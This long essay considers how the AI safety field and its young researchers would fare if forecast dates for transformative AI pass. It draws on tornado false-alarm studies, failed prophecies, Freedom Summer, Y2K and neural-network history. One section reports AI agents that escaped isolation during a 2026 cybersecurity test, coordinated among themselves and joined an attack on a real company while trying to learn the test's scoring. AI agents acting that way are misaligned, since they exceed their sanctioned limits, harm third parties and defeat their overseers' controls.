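Early in 2025, a writer sympathetic to AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had proved false and found none that qualified, although critics often say that the field has already raised false alarms. The best-known public warnings of 2023, including the open letter that called for a six-month pause, gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong until 2043.

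One mistake the writer found was in a proposal by The Future Society, a non-profit, for strict rules on models that might pose an existential risk. The proposal set the lower limit at 10^23 operations of training computation, but Meta had already released a model above that limit, and nothing terrible had happened. The writer thought this contributed to the impression of crying wolf, but didn't count it as a failed prediction, because a proposal to regulate is not a forecast.

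This was a weak search because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer, and the standard was stricter than the one most listeners use. In the discussion that followed, people argued over a popular account that had described a laboratory experiment as a sign that everyone might soon be dead. One side thought the account had summarised the researchers fairly. The other thought that someone can mislead without saying anything false, and that the public is entitled to judge them for it.

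The search also came too early to catch the claims most at risk of being proved wrong. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In August, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told the Atlantic that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over" (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). Amodei had written in February that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Anyone who repeats the search in 2031 may find more. The writer accepted this, and thought it would be fair to say the field had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity emerged within ten years.

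### A date, a probability and a precaution

"Transformative AI will arrive in 2027" is a forecast of a date, and it is wrong if transformative AI doesn't arrive that year. "There is a 27% chance that it will arrive by 2028" is a probability. If it doesn't arrive by then, that counts only slightly against the forecaster, who put most of the probability on later years. "Companies should test models for dangerous skills before releasing them" is a precaution. It can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. A precaution can still be a mistake if it does more harm than the risk justifies. A critic of the field pointed out that a pause could hold back medical research to prevent a danger that was never going to occur.

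Audiences mistake tentative forecasts for firm predictions for several reasons. A headline has room for one year, and journalists reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction although it was meant as an illustration. Many people also doubt that a probability means anything for an event that has never happened. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post, suggests that this doubt explains a misunderstanding in one such discussion, because people in the field apply probabilities to everything, while others reserve them for weather, baseball and coin tosses. Finally, people who demand urgent action sound certain, whatever probability they give.

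In his essay for Forethought, Ord says he thinks most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario. He also fears that the damage to the forecasters' credibility will extend to the wider community around them.

How much credibility a forecaster should lose over a missed date depends on how much probability they gave to later dates. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution put 24% of the probability after January 2037, and Ord's, for a roughly similar threshold, put a little over 50% there. If such AI has not arrived by then, someone who had trusted the two equally should give Kokotajlo's forecast about a third of their confidence and Ord's about two thirds. Kokotajlo would lose real standing, but much less than someone who had said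 such AI was certain to arrive by 2030.

A forecaster's dates should also move later as time passes without the predicted event, even if they learn nothing else. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the AI he forecasts hasn't arrived when the current term ends in January 2029, the 28% is ruled out and the other probabilities are scaled up to total 100%. The chance for the next term rises from 35% to 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to about the beginning of 2033. To an outsider this looks like changing the prediction to avoid being wrong, although the later date follows from the original forecast.

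Forecasters can also respond to a missed date dishonestly. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critical essay from late 2025, describes two bad responses. One is to reinterpret events so that the prediction seems right, for instance by claiming that AI would have become far more powerful if safety measures had not held it back. The other is to postpone the date each year, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving Teslas. The essay notes that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year. In the example from Kokotajlo's distribution, the passage of time alone would take almost three years to move the median that far, so the Metaculus forecasters must have changed their minds about something else. Changing their minds does not discredit them, and several prominent forecasts have since moved earlier again. But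 the essay is right that repeated changes are a reason to re-examine the whole argument, not just the date.

### How people respond to false tornado warnings

Researchers have studied false alarms most closely in weather forecasting. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Forecasters have long feared that false alarms would lead people to ignore later warnings, but much of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

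*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false were less likely to respond to a warning by looking for information, protecting their property or taking shelter. The researchers interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county, then compared what they said they had done with the share of the county's warnings over three years that had been false. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 2% lower odds of a stronger response, or about 18% lower odds for ten points.

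These people didn't seem to know how often the warnings were wrong. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false alarms. After other factors were taken into account, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. It should have if people stopped responding because they had lost faith in the warnings. Something else about these counties may therefore explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

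*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in a larger sample, that the actual share of false warnings in people's counties did not predict whether they had taken protective action. The study matched four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States to local records. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39%. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44% would be more critical of it and 38% would second-guess it. False alarms mostly left people relieved and grateful, and no angrier than before.

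These answers make respondents look more cautious than they are, since few people like to admit that they would ignore a tornado siren. Most of the counties also had very high false-alarm ratios, which makes any effect of the ratio harder to detect. Casualty records avoid the first problem. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 onwards and found that they killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false, after allowing for tornado strength and warning length. Trainor and colleagues put the effect in Simmons and Sutter's casualty research at 29 to 40%. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the National Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri, after the devastating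 2011 tornado there.

An AI safety field that said nothing until it was sure would also risk losing trust, because the danger could arrive before the warning. In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) examined how errors affect trust in the National Weather Service and people's willingness to act on its warnings. They found that both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning lowered trust.

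The research suggests that false alarms do some harm but don't make most people stop listening. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, which regularly reminds people why the warnings exist, whereas no warning of an AI catastrophe has come true. Sheltering for half an hour also takes little effort, and no lobby profits from persuading people to stay outside. AI regulation is expensive for powerful companies, and its opponents will keep reminding people of a missed date.

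The number of false alarms may matter less than whether there has been one at all. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* reports an experiment on alerts that tell drivers to make way. Drivers who had received a false alert moved over more slowly the next time, but two false alerts did no more harm than one. If audiences treat AI forecasts the same way, the field will lose most of its credibility at the first famous missed date, probably 2027, and a later miss in 2030 will add little to the damage. This is a guess based on a study of drivers, whose alerts came far closer together than the deadlines in AI forecasts.

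### Declared wrong in 2025

The field got a preview of a missed date in the second half of 2025. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it felt like an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many users were disappointed. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

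The decisive events in *AI 2027* were not due until 2027, and the boasts about GPT-5 came from the company that sold it. But a disappointing product was enough for officials who disliked the field's proposals to declare the field discredited, and careful wording would not have stopped them.

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to an article for MIT Technology Review, describes how researchers answered, drawing on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said they had moved their forecasts for dangerous systems slightly later over the past year, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, was relieved to have more time. Kokotajlo called the officials' statements "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that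 even AGI within 30 years would justify having many people working on the problem.

Russell's and Toner's answers hold up if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, but they fit some parts of the field better than others. Russell's book about controlling AI does not depend on a particular year. A person who left university because they expected a crisis by 2030 can't say that imminence was never part of the argument. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long doubted claims of rapid progress, is harsher. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but helped to speed it up. If he is right, they did harm even if their forecasts were honest.

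The officials' verdict soon looked wrong, because within about a year METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic had led forecasters to bring their dates forward again. Sceptics can lose credibility too. At the start of 2026, a writer for The Argument reviewed other people's predictions for 2025 and found that those based on dislike of AI or general faith in technology had done very badly. The field's opponents may therefore have little standing to criticise its forecasts in 2028, though a poor record seldom stops people in politics from criticising others.

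### Evidence that does not depend on a date

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, and Altman said he agreed.

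People in AI safety had warned for years that capable agents might get round the limits set for them. The incidents support that warning whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2048. They also change what kind of false alarm a missed date would be. Trainor and colleagues found that the public disagrees about what "false alarm" means. For 41% of respondents it meant a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, such as "a funnel cloud that never touched down", while for 35% it meant a warning given without good reason. After 2026, a fair-minded person would find it hard to argue that the field's warnings were of the second kind.

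The incidents prove less than some people in the field might like. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, which is much less serious than planning to seize power. Companies also found out what had happened and responded. If that continues for twenty years, the public may come to see rogue agents, like computer viruses, as a nuisance that specialists handle. The third reader's objection from 2023 would then apply to the incidents too.

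The companies' calls for restraint also help, because their leaders would share the embarrassment of a missed date. In 2023, the fear was that a few scientists and sympathetic politicians would look foolish. Since then, the heads of the leading companies have said publicly that development may be going too fast. An official in 2035 could not dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders had held, although some critics will assume that the companies want to impress investors or burden competitors.

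### Who would bear the loss

Named forecasters have the most credibility to lose from a missed date, but they can also defend themselves best. Kokotajlo can point to a published probability distribution, a record of revisions and an assessment of how *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 turned out. Some readers will respect that more than a lucky guess, while others will remember only the year in the title.

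For organisations, the risk depends on what they produce. METR's measurements remain useful even if every forecast based on them fails. An advocacy group that raised money on the claim that only two years remained will have to explain itself to donors and to the politicians it persuaded. Those politicians also risk ridicule, and their colleagues will notice if it lasts for years. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark. Bender and Hanna (2026) treated it as the latest stage in his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype.

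Junior staff made no public forecast, so it would be unfair for them to lose credibility. But people often judge a field as a whole. In the tornado study, the county's record mattered, and residents had no way of knowing which forecaster had issued which warning. Someone who ran evaluations at a small non-profit in 2026 may find in 2032 that an interviewer at a ministry associates the non-profit's name with a failed prediction. Unlike a forecaster, that person has no track record to point to in reply, only a job listed on a CV.

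Nobody has measured how often this happens, and it may be rare. Employers who use AI will probably care more about whether a candidate can test a model than about what the candidate's former director told a newspaper. The risk is greatest for people who want to work for a new government after working on urgent campaigns, because the deadline was part of their job.

The patiently trained cohort would also suffer most of this loss. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2031 would enter a field with the same damaged reputation, but their qualification would still mean something to people who have never heard of AI safety or think poorly of it. A cohort that had expected AI to take decades would probably also have made fewer claims tied to specific dates, so the field might have lost less credibility. Only these two differences can be attributed to having trained for an early date.

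### Before the date passes

The researcher who raised the problem in 2023 wanted people in the field to say plainly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade. They also advised against antagonising people who work on AI's present harms, because those people would soon look right if dangerous AI arrived late. The two groups already wanted many of the same things, including outside evaluation of models and legal liability for companies.

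The opposing view is that hedged language doesn't move politicians. One commenter in the 2025 discussion, who put the chance of doom from AGI at around 90%, was willing to look foolish if the world survived. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, credibility saved for later is useless, so a person who is nearly sure of that date has reason to risk all of it now. The argument is much weaker for anyone who gives late arrival a chance of one in ten or more, and weaker still when other people's credibility is also at stake. A director who names a year in an interview also risks the reputation of their junior staff, who probably had no say in it.

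| Who | What ties them to the date | What they can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Named forecasters | A year or scenario under their name | Publish the whole distribution, how it will shift if nothing happens, and which results would change it |
| Organisations | Campaigns and appeals that mention a deadline | Present proposals as precautions, and explain why each would still make sense in 2040 |
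| Junior staff | The name of their employer and field | Publish work under their own name that a sceptic can check |

A forecaster who publishes a distribution can later prove that a slip from 2030 to 2033 was what the original numbers implied, though Kokotajlo's experience shows that this will not prevent bad headlines. A statement of what would change their mind is useful only if it is specific. "I will reconsider if progress slows" is too vague to commit them to anything. They could instead say that if AI agents still can't run a month-long research project without help by the end of 2029, they will move their median to 2040 or later. If that happens and they keep their word, they will at least have shown that they can be trusted to admit a mistake.

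## What happened to earlier groups that prepared for something that came late or never?

People who prepared for a change that came late or never usually kept their convictions after giving up their plans. The best evidence comes from American activists of the 1960s. Twenty years later they were still unusually political, but they had lower incomes and less settled private lives than similar people who had not taken part. Weaker evidence comes from religious groups that named a day for the end of the world, programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000, and researchers and campaigners who worked through decades of neglect.

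### Freedom Summer

More than 1,000 people went to Mississippi between June and August 1964 to register Black voters and teach in "Freedom Schools". Most were white students from northern colleges. *Social Movement Participation and Life Course* (Tsukada, 1992) describes them as privileged, academically strong and very optimistic about what they could achieve. They risked arrest, beatings and death for a project that lasted less than three months, about as long as the main phase of a MATS fellowship.

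The sociologist Doug McAdam studied how the summer changed the volunteers by comparing them with applicants who had been accepted but stayed away. He had application forms from both groups. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) compares questionnaires from 212 volunteers and 118 no-shows, completed about two decades after the project. McAdam also interviewed 40 people from each group. According to *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties* (2008), a review of his book, the two groups had been very similar before the summer, except that the no-shows had fewer ties to other people in the campaign.

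Sherkat and Blocker (1997), in *Explaining the Political and Personal Consequences of Protest*, studied a less committed group, people who had joined ordinary antiwar and student protests. They used data from 1973 and 1982 on the same young people, who were in their mid-thirties by 1982.

| | Freedom Summer volunteers, compared with no-shows | Ordinary protesters, compared with non-protesters |
|---|---|---|
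| Politics | More active, in the short and long term | More liberal |
| Education | Less time enrolled during the 1960s | More education |
| Work | Later full-time work, more job changes, lower income | More often in educated "new class" occupations |
| Family | More divorce | Later marriage, less likely to have children |

The volunteers earned less partly because they started full-time work later and partly because they looked for jobs in activism, so some of the loss was a choice. The difference in education is more useful for judging the short-timeline cohort. Ordinary protesters ended up more educated than non-protesters, even after Sherkat and Blocker adjusted for the factors that made people likely to protest. This may be because students could protest and still attend class, whereas many of the volunteers spent years organising after they came home. Neither study tested this explanation.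 If it is right, a student who runs an AI safety group while finishing a degree more closely resembles the protesters, and one who leaves for a full-time post more closely resembles the volunteers.

Even modest involvement may have had some drawbacks. *Consequences of Social Movements* (2008), a review of the research, describes a random national survey of Americans born between 1943 and 1964. People who had taken part in movements were more likely to have divorced and to have been unemployed for a long time after their education, and less likely to have married or had children. The survey does not show whether they regretted taking part.

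Accounts of McAdam's results differ on marriage. According to a summary of his article, volunteers and no-shows married at the same rate in the short term, but according to the review of his book, the volunteers' rate was lower. Both can be true if more of the volunteers' marriages had ended by the 1980s. The reviewer also distrusts McAdam's marriage table because, in its census comparison, 82% of men but only 74% of women are married. That gap doesn't prove an error, since women often marry men from an older age group.

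A better reason for caution is that people who withdrew at the last moment may already have been more careful, and careful people tend to have steadier careers anyway. Another is that McAdam's questionnaires cover only about 29% of the 720 volunteers and 49% of the 241 no-shows whose forms he had. As in the MATS surveys, people who had drifted away were probably the least likely to answer, which would make the volunteers look more faithful than they were.

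Contact with other volunteers seems to have mattered a great deal, because those who stayed in touch were the most active politically. But many felt cut off from everyone else. Milan's *Personal costs of activism* quotes McAdam as saying that their lifelong commitment had left them with "a degree of alienation and social isolation" that grew over time.

An intense program does not always have such lasting effects. Teach For America sends people to teach in under-resourced schools for two years. In a lecture reported by Hamilton College, McAdam compared three groups from the 1990s: those who completed the two years, those who left early and those who turned down a place. Those who finished were less likely than the other two groups to vote, or to donate to or take part in activist organisations, though the differences were fairly small. Those who had turned down a place did the most voluntary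 service overall.

McAdam suggested that the teachers started with fewer illusions than the students of 1964, that their program's organisers were less radical than Freedom Summer's, and that Freedom Summer sent people home to continue the cause. AI safety fellowships are closer to Freedom Summer in that last respect, because they also try to keep people working on the problem afterwards.

The comparison with AI safety is weakest on marketable skills and deadlines. Registering voters taught few skills that companies would pay for, while an AI safety fellow learns to program and run experiments. The volunteers also weren't preparing for something expected by a particular date. They soon saw much of their first aim achieved when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, but the wider change that many of them went on to seek did not arrive.

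### Students who expected a revolution

Student radicals in Isla Vista, a neighbourhood beside the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected a revolution soon. Between February and June 1970 the area had three violent uprisings. National Guard troops and police occupied it, police gunfire killed a student, and the authorities arrested more than 900 people. Jack Whalen and Richard Flacks later interviewed 18 people who had played significant roles in the protests. According to Tsukada's summary of the interviews, activists had believed that revolution was imminent and had stopped imagining any other future.

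One of them realised that no revolution was coming after seeing a newspaper poll that suggested only about 10% of the public shared the activists' views. Another felt "tremendously burned out". Several withdrew from politics within months, but most looked for ways to combine their politics with an ordinary life. Some joined the women's movement, some set up alternative institutions or tried to be radicals within a profession, and others joined a disciplined communist organisation.

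By the mid-1970s many were dissatisfied with these arrangements, because the groups demanded more than people could give while building a life of their own. In the second half of the decade, most of those still politically active moved towards individual activism and more stable careers, partly because they were tired of having barely enough money to live on.

These activists took roughly five to ten years to adjust. If people who had prepared for transformative AI by 2030 took equally long after it failed to arrive, someone born in 2001 would settle into steady work in their mid-to-late thirties. They would still have time for a long second career, though not for every kind of training.

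Eighteen prominent people from one town cannot show what usually happens. They also wanted the revolution and thought they were helping to bring it about, whereas most people in AI safety would be glad if the danger came later. Larger follow-up studies of 1960s activists also found lasting political commitment and lower pay, and many of the former activists worked in teaching and other helping professions, but *Consequences of Social Movements* notes that such studies often had few subjects and no comparison group.

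### The flood of 1954

The best-known account of a failed doomsday prediction is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings too aggressively.

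The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. They reported that the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin announced a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the members began telling the press about it. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with events. They argued that committed believers who support one another ease this discomfort by persuading others.

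Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had sought converts for months before the predicted flood. A magazine published Laughead's first letter announcing the flood in September 1954, and the researchers described in their notes "a vigorous attempt to sell" the message to visiting teenagers. On Christmas Day, an observer saw no sign of recruitment. The group soon broke up, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to collect her.

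The observers also influenced the group. Martin and her followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, at Riecken's request, made a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Only then did Martin write the message that the psychologists presented as the group's own response to failure.

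Kelly's evidence about recruitment and interference is strong. His evidence about belief is less complete. It relies partly on Martin's silence about the flood in later writings, and he found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a news report saying that not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments completely overturn the older research. Kelly's account also shows that Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood but kept believing in messages from aliens, part of the world view that had made the flood plausible.

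Evidence from other groups gives little support to the idea that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent. Kelly cites a study of Pentecostals who lost their conviction and did not seek more converts after a missed apocalypse, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and research finding that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after failed dates. If AI safety responded in the same way, a missed date would slow recruitment and leave the field smaller in 2045, but it would not suggest that its members were unmoved by evidence.

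### The price of certainty

Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, announced that the Rapture would occur on 21 May 2011, when God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of horror. He calculated the date by adding 7,000 years to his date for Noah's flood, and said there was "no longer any question" about the result. News reports described followers who spent their savings or wound down their businesses, and several followers told researchers they had made similar decisions.

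In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers believed his prediction of the Rapture. Outside his Bible study in California, they offered people $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. The later payment would come after the predicted Rapture, when believers expected money to be worthless. For comparison, they made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Judgment Day but do not set a date.

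The Adventists typically accepted $7 in four weeks in place of $5 immediately. Of Camping's 23 followers, all but one refused even a very large later payment. The researchers used this equation to turn the choices into beliefs:

5 = d × p × v

Here d is the value people place on a dollar in four weeks, p is the chance that the world continues as normal, and v is the later payment a person finds just as good as $5. The Adventists' choice gives d = 5/7, or about 0.71. With v at $500, p is about 1.4%, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture.

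The sample was small, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some refused because the choice seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. They were probably among the stricter believers, so the study is unlikely to have recruited only the most extreme followers.

After the day passed, the followers were harder to reach, so the researchers read 1,538 posts on an online forum instead. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator proposed that the Rapture would follow Jerusalem time. When that time passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving. New dates followed until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. The posts don't show what happened to people who had stopped posting, or whether anyone recovered their savings.

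Unlike such a prophecy, a probability forecast allows for other dates, so people can plan for those too. Someone 90% sure of Camping's date would have chosen the later payment once it reached about $70, and someone 50% sure would have done so at $14. Forecasters can also revise their figures as new measurements come in, whereas Camping's calculation gave his followers nothing to measure until the day itself.

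But someone can state a probability and still behave like Camping's followers. A student who says there is a 40% chance of a late arrival, but gives up a degree, savings and every other fallback, is acting as if that chance were close to zero. The student's plans don't match the forecast, though this doesn't make the forecast a prophecy.

The Adventists show that a sense of urgency can survive failed predictions. Their church grew out of the Millerites, who wrongly predicted that Judgment Day would come in 1843, and then in 1844. The branch that became the Adventists stopped setting dates but still believed the end was near. Adventists in the experiment put the chance of the end coming in their lifetime at about 40% on average, yet they made ordinary choices about money.

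### Programmers and the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, a flaw known as the Y2K bug. Companies and governments worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing them beforehand. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the bug had been a hoax or a panic.

The quiet New Year of 2000 could mean either that the Y2K repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also avoided disaster. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Some software did fail, including a British program that gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs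 therefore prevented some harm, though part of the money was probably wasted.

If governments deliberately slowed AI development, the AI safety field would find it even harder to prove its worth than Y2K engineers did. Those engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see whether it failed, but nobody could observe what would have happened without the limits on AI.

No one seems to have tracked what happened to the programmers as a group. Companies had brought some out of retirement because they knew COBOL, an old programming language, and they could retire again. Indian software firms used Y2K contracts to win long-term customers in the United States and Europe, which gave many of their staff a route to other work. Younger American programmers had a harder time, but the dot-com crash came only months later, so its effect is hard to separate from that of Y2K work ending. COBOL stayed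 in use. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's old computers, the state's governor publicly appealed for people who knew the language.

Unlike AI safety workers, Y2K programmers had a fixed deadline. They were also doing ordinary paid work for employers who would need other software after it passed. Few had to give up an education or a career plan to do it, so the end of the project was a smaller shock than the late arrival of transformative AI would be for someone who had left university to work on AI safety.

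### Neural networks and expert systems

Neural network research is a more encouraging case. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, lost much of their support after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. Interest returned in the mid-1980s, when researchers showed how to train networks with several layers, and faded again during the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate in 1972 and was in his sixties when he and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced most of the field that the method worked.

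The researchers who persisted had more stable support than short grants. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had university posts, which gave them a salary, students and the freedom to study an unfashionable subject. Yann LeCun worked for many years at Bell Labs and its successor, where his networks read handwritten cheques for banks. From 2004, a small Canadian program led by Hinton paid for researchers to meet and exchange ideas. The work of these researchers also produced useful results along the way, so they could justify it without promising human-level AI by a particular year.

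In the early 1980s companies hired many people to build expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had collected from human experts, for instance to check that a customer's computer order contained the right parts. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules did not cover, and by the late 1980s the market for the special computers that ran many of them had collapsed. Business software still uses some of the techniques. The people who built expert systems could move into other programming jobs, though there seems to be no careful study of how many did or what they lost by moving.

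Persistence alone does not make a research program succeed. Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as rules, in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. He had steady funding, loyal colleagues and at least as much patience as Hinton, but Cyc never became the basis of general AI. The neural-network researchers succeeded partly because their idea was right and faster computers and more data eventually became available.

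This case closely resembles that of the short-timeline cohort, because the event the researchers hoped for did come decades late. The main difference is what they had before the wait began. Hinton had a doctorate and could become a professor who trained others, including the two students who shared his success in 2012. A researcher on a four-month grant has the same reason to persist but much less support. People who made AI work could also profit from it in the end, while safety research may not pay unless laws or customers demand it.

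### Keeping knowledge through quiet decades

A field can lose nearly all of its public support and still matter later if a few people keep it going. Verta Taylor's 1989 study of the American women's movement describes how the National Woman's Party did this. The movement shrank after women won the vote in 1920, and by the 1950s most Americans saw little need for it. The party, with a small and ageing membership, kept campaigning for an equal rights amendment to the constitution.

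Taylor called this condition abeyance, in which a movement survives without growing. She identified several features that made it possible. Members were deeply committed and stayed for a long time, a few leaders made most decisions, and the group admitted members selectively. It also had its own culture, built on friendships and a headquarters in Washington where some members lived. Many had their own money or professional careers, so they did not need the movement to pay them.

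When feminism revived in the 1960s, the party had contacts, arguments and a specific demand ready. Its members lobbied for the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to ban sex discrimination, and some later joined new organisations. Congress approved the equal rights amendment in 1972, almost fifty years after the party first had it introduced.

The features that held the group together also kept it small, white and mostly well-off, and it attracted few younger women. An AI safety field that shrank to a core of old friends might preserve its knowledge in the same way but be just as poor at passing it on. The comparison is limited, though, because the argument for equal rights hardly changed between 1923 and 1972, while technical knowledge about AI will go out of date unless people keep working with new systems.

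An organisation can lose technical knowledge without ever closing. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the government had lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material for certain nuclear warheads. The agency responsible had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

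Policy expertise can also disappear for lack of money. The MacArthur Foundation, then one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Russia invaded Ukraine the following year, and nuclear threats returned to the news. A funder who waits for public concern before paying for expertise will often be too late, because the experts will have found other jobs.

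### The people who are hard to find

The groups that lasted had ways to support themselves while they waited. Professors had salaries, the National Woman's Party had members with their own money, and Y2K programmers had employers with other work for them. Ties between members also helped, both in Mississippi and in Washington. None of this required a correct forecast. The people who seem to have struggled most, such as the activists in Isla Vista, got their income, friendships and sense of purpose all from a cause that had suddenly lost its urgency.

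That pattern is tentative, because famous survivors are much easier to study than people who left. Hinton gives interviews about the decades when neural networks had little support, but people who abandoned the field in 1975, or stayed until 1995 without a permanent post, usually don't. Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first learning networks in the 1950s, died in 1971, long before the method succeeded. Asking only the prize-winners how to endure a long delay would show what they had in common, but not how many others had the same qualities and failed.

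Research on religious groups has the same fault. In a separate literature review, Kelly re-examined five groups that one influential scholar had presented as survivors of failed prophecy. Two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Destroyed groups leave few members to interview, which is partly why scholars had concluded that failed prophecy seldom destroys a group.

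Freedom Summer avoids much of this problem because McAdam started from 1964 application forms rather than people still well known in the 1980s. AI safety fellowships could do the same, since they already know whom they admitted in 2026 and who turned down a place. If they kept those lists, with permission to contact people again, a researcher in 2045 could compare the two groups, including those who left the field after a year.

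## Which preparation still pays off in the 2040s?

The earlier groups that coped best with a long wait had salaried posts, their own money or other work to go to. People who entered AI safety in the 2020s can still acquire most of these. Some kinds of preparation gain value over twenty years because they attract people or money, which then attract more. Others roughly keep their value, and some are useful only while the companies, officials and AI systems of 2026 remain in place.

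| Preparation | Over twenty years | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fields and organisations | Grows | They recruit people their founders never meet | Weak: a few successes |
| Trained students | Grows | Students later train others | Weak: depends on how many stay |
| Careers inside governments | Grows | Authority increases with rank | Weak: plausible but little studied |
| Savings | Grows | Returns compound | Strong for broad investments, weak for one company's shares |
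| Laws and standards | Holds | Legislators seldom reopen settled questions | Strong for American state laws, weak for AI |
| Foundational research | Holds | It does not depend on one design of AI | Weak: famous cases only |
| Contacts across sectors | Holds with upkeep | Few events damage every sector at once | Weak |
| Published record | Holds if outsiders accept where it appeared | Strangers can check it | Mixed |
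| Health and outside relationships | Holds with upkeep | They make a change of career bearable | Moderate for health, weak for relationships |
| Plans for present laboratories and officials | Decays | Companies and governments change | Strong for officials, moderate for companies |
| Access through one employer or administration | Decays | It ends when the job or the administration does | Strong |
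| Knowledge of current AI news | Decays | Newer events replace it | Moderate: obvious but unmeasured |

### Work that can grow

Ord's essay for Forethought lists work that yields benefits only after several years. His examples are founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, foundational research, a PhD, a major career change, rising through a government or another large organisation, and training students. He writes that quicker projects would outperform most of these over the next three years, but that the slow ones can do far better over longer periods.

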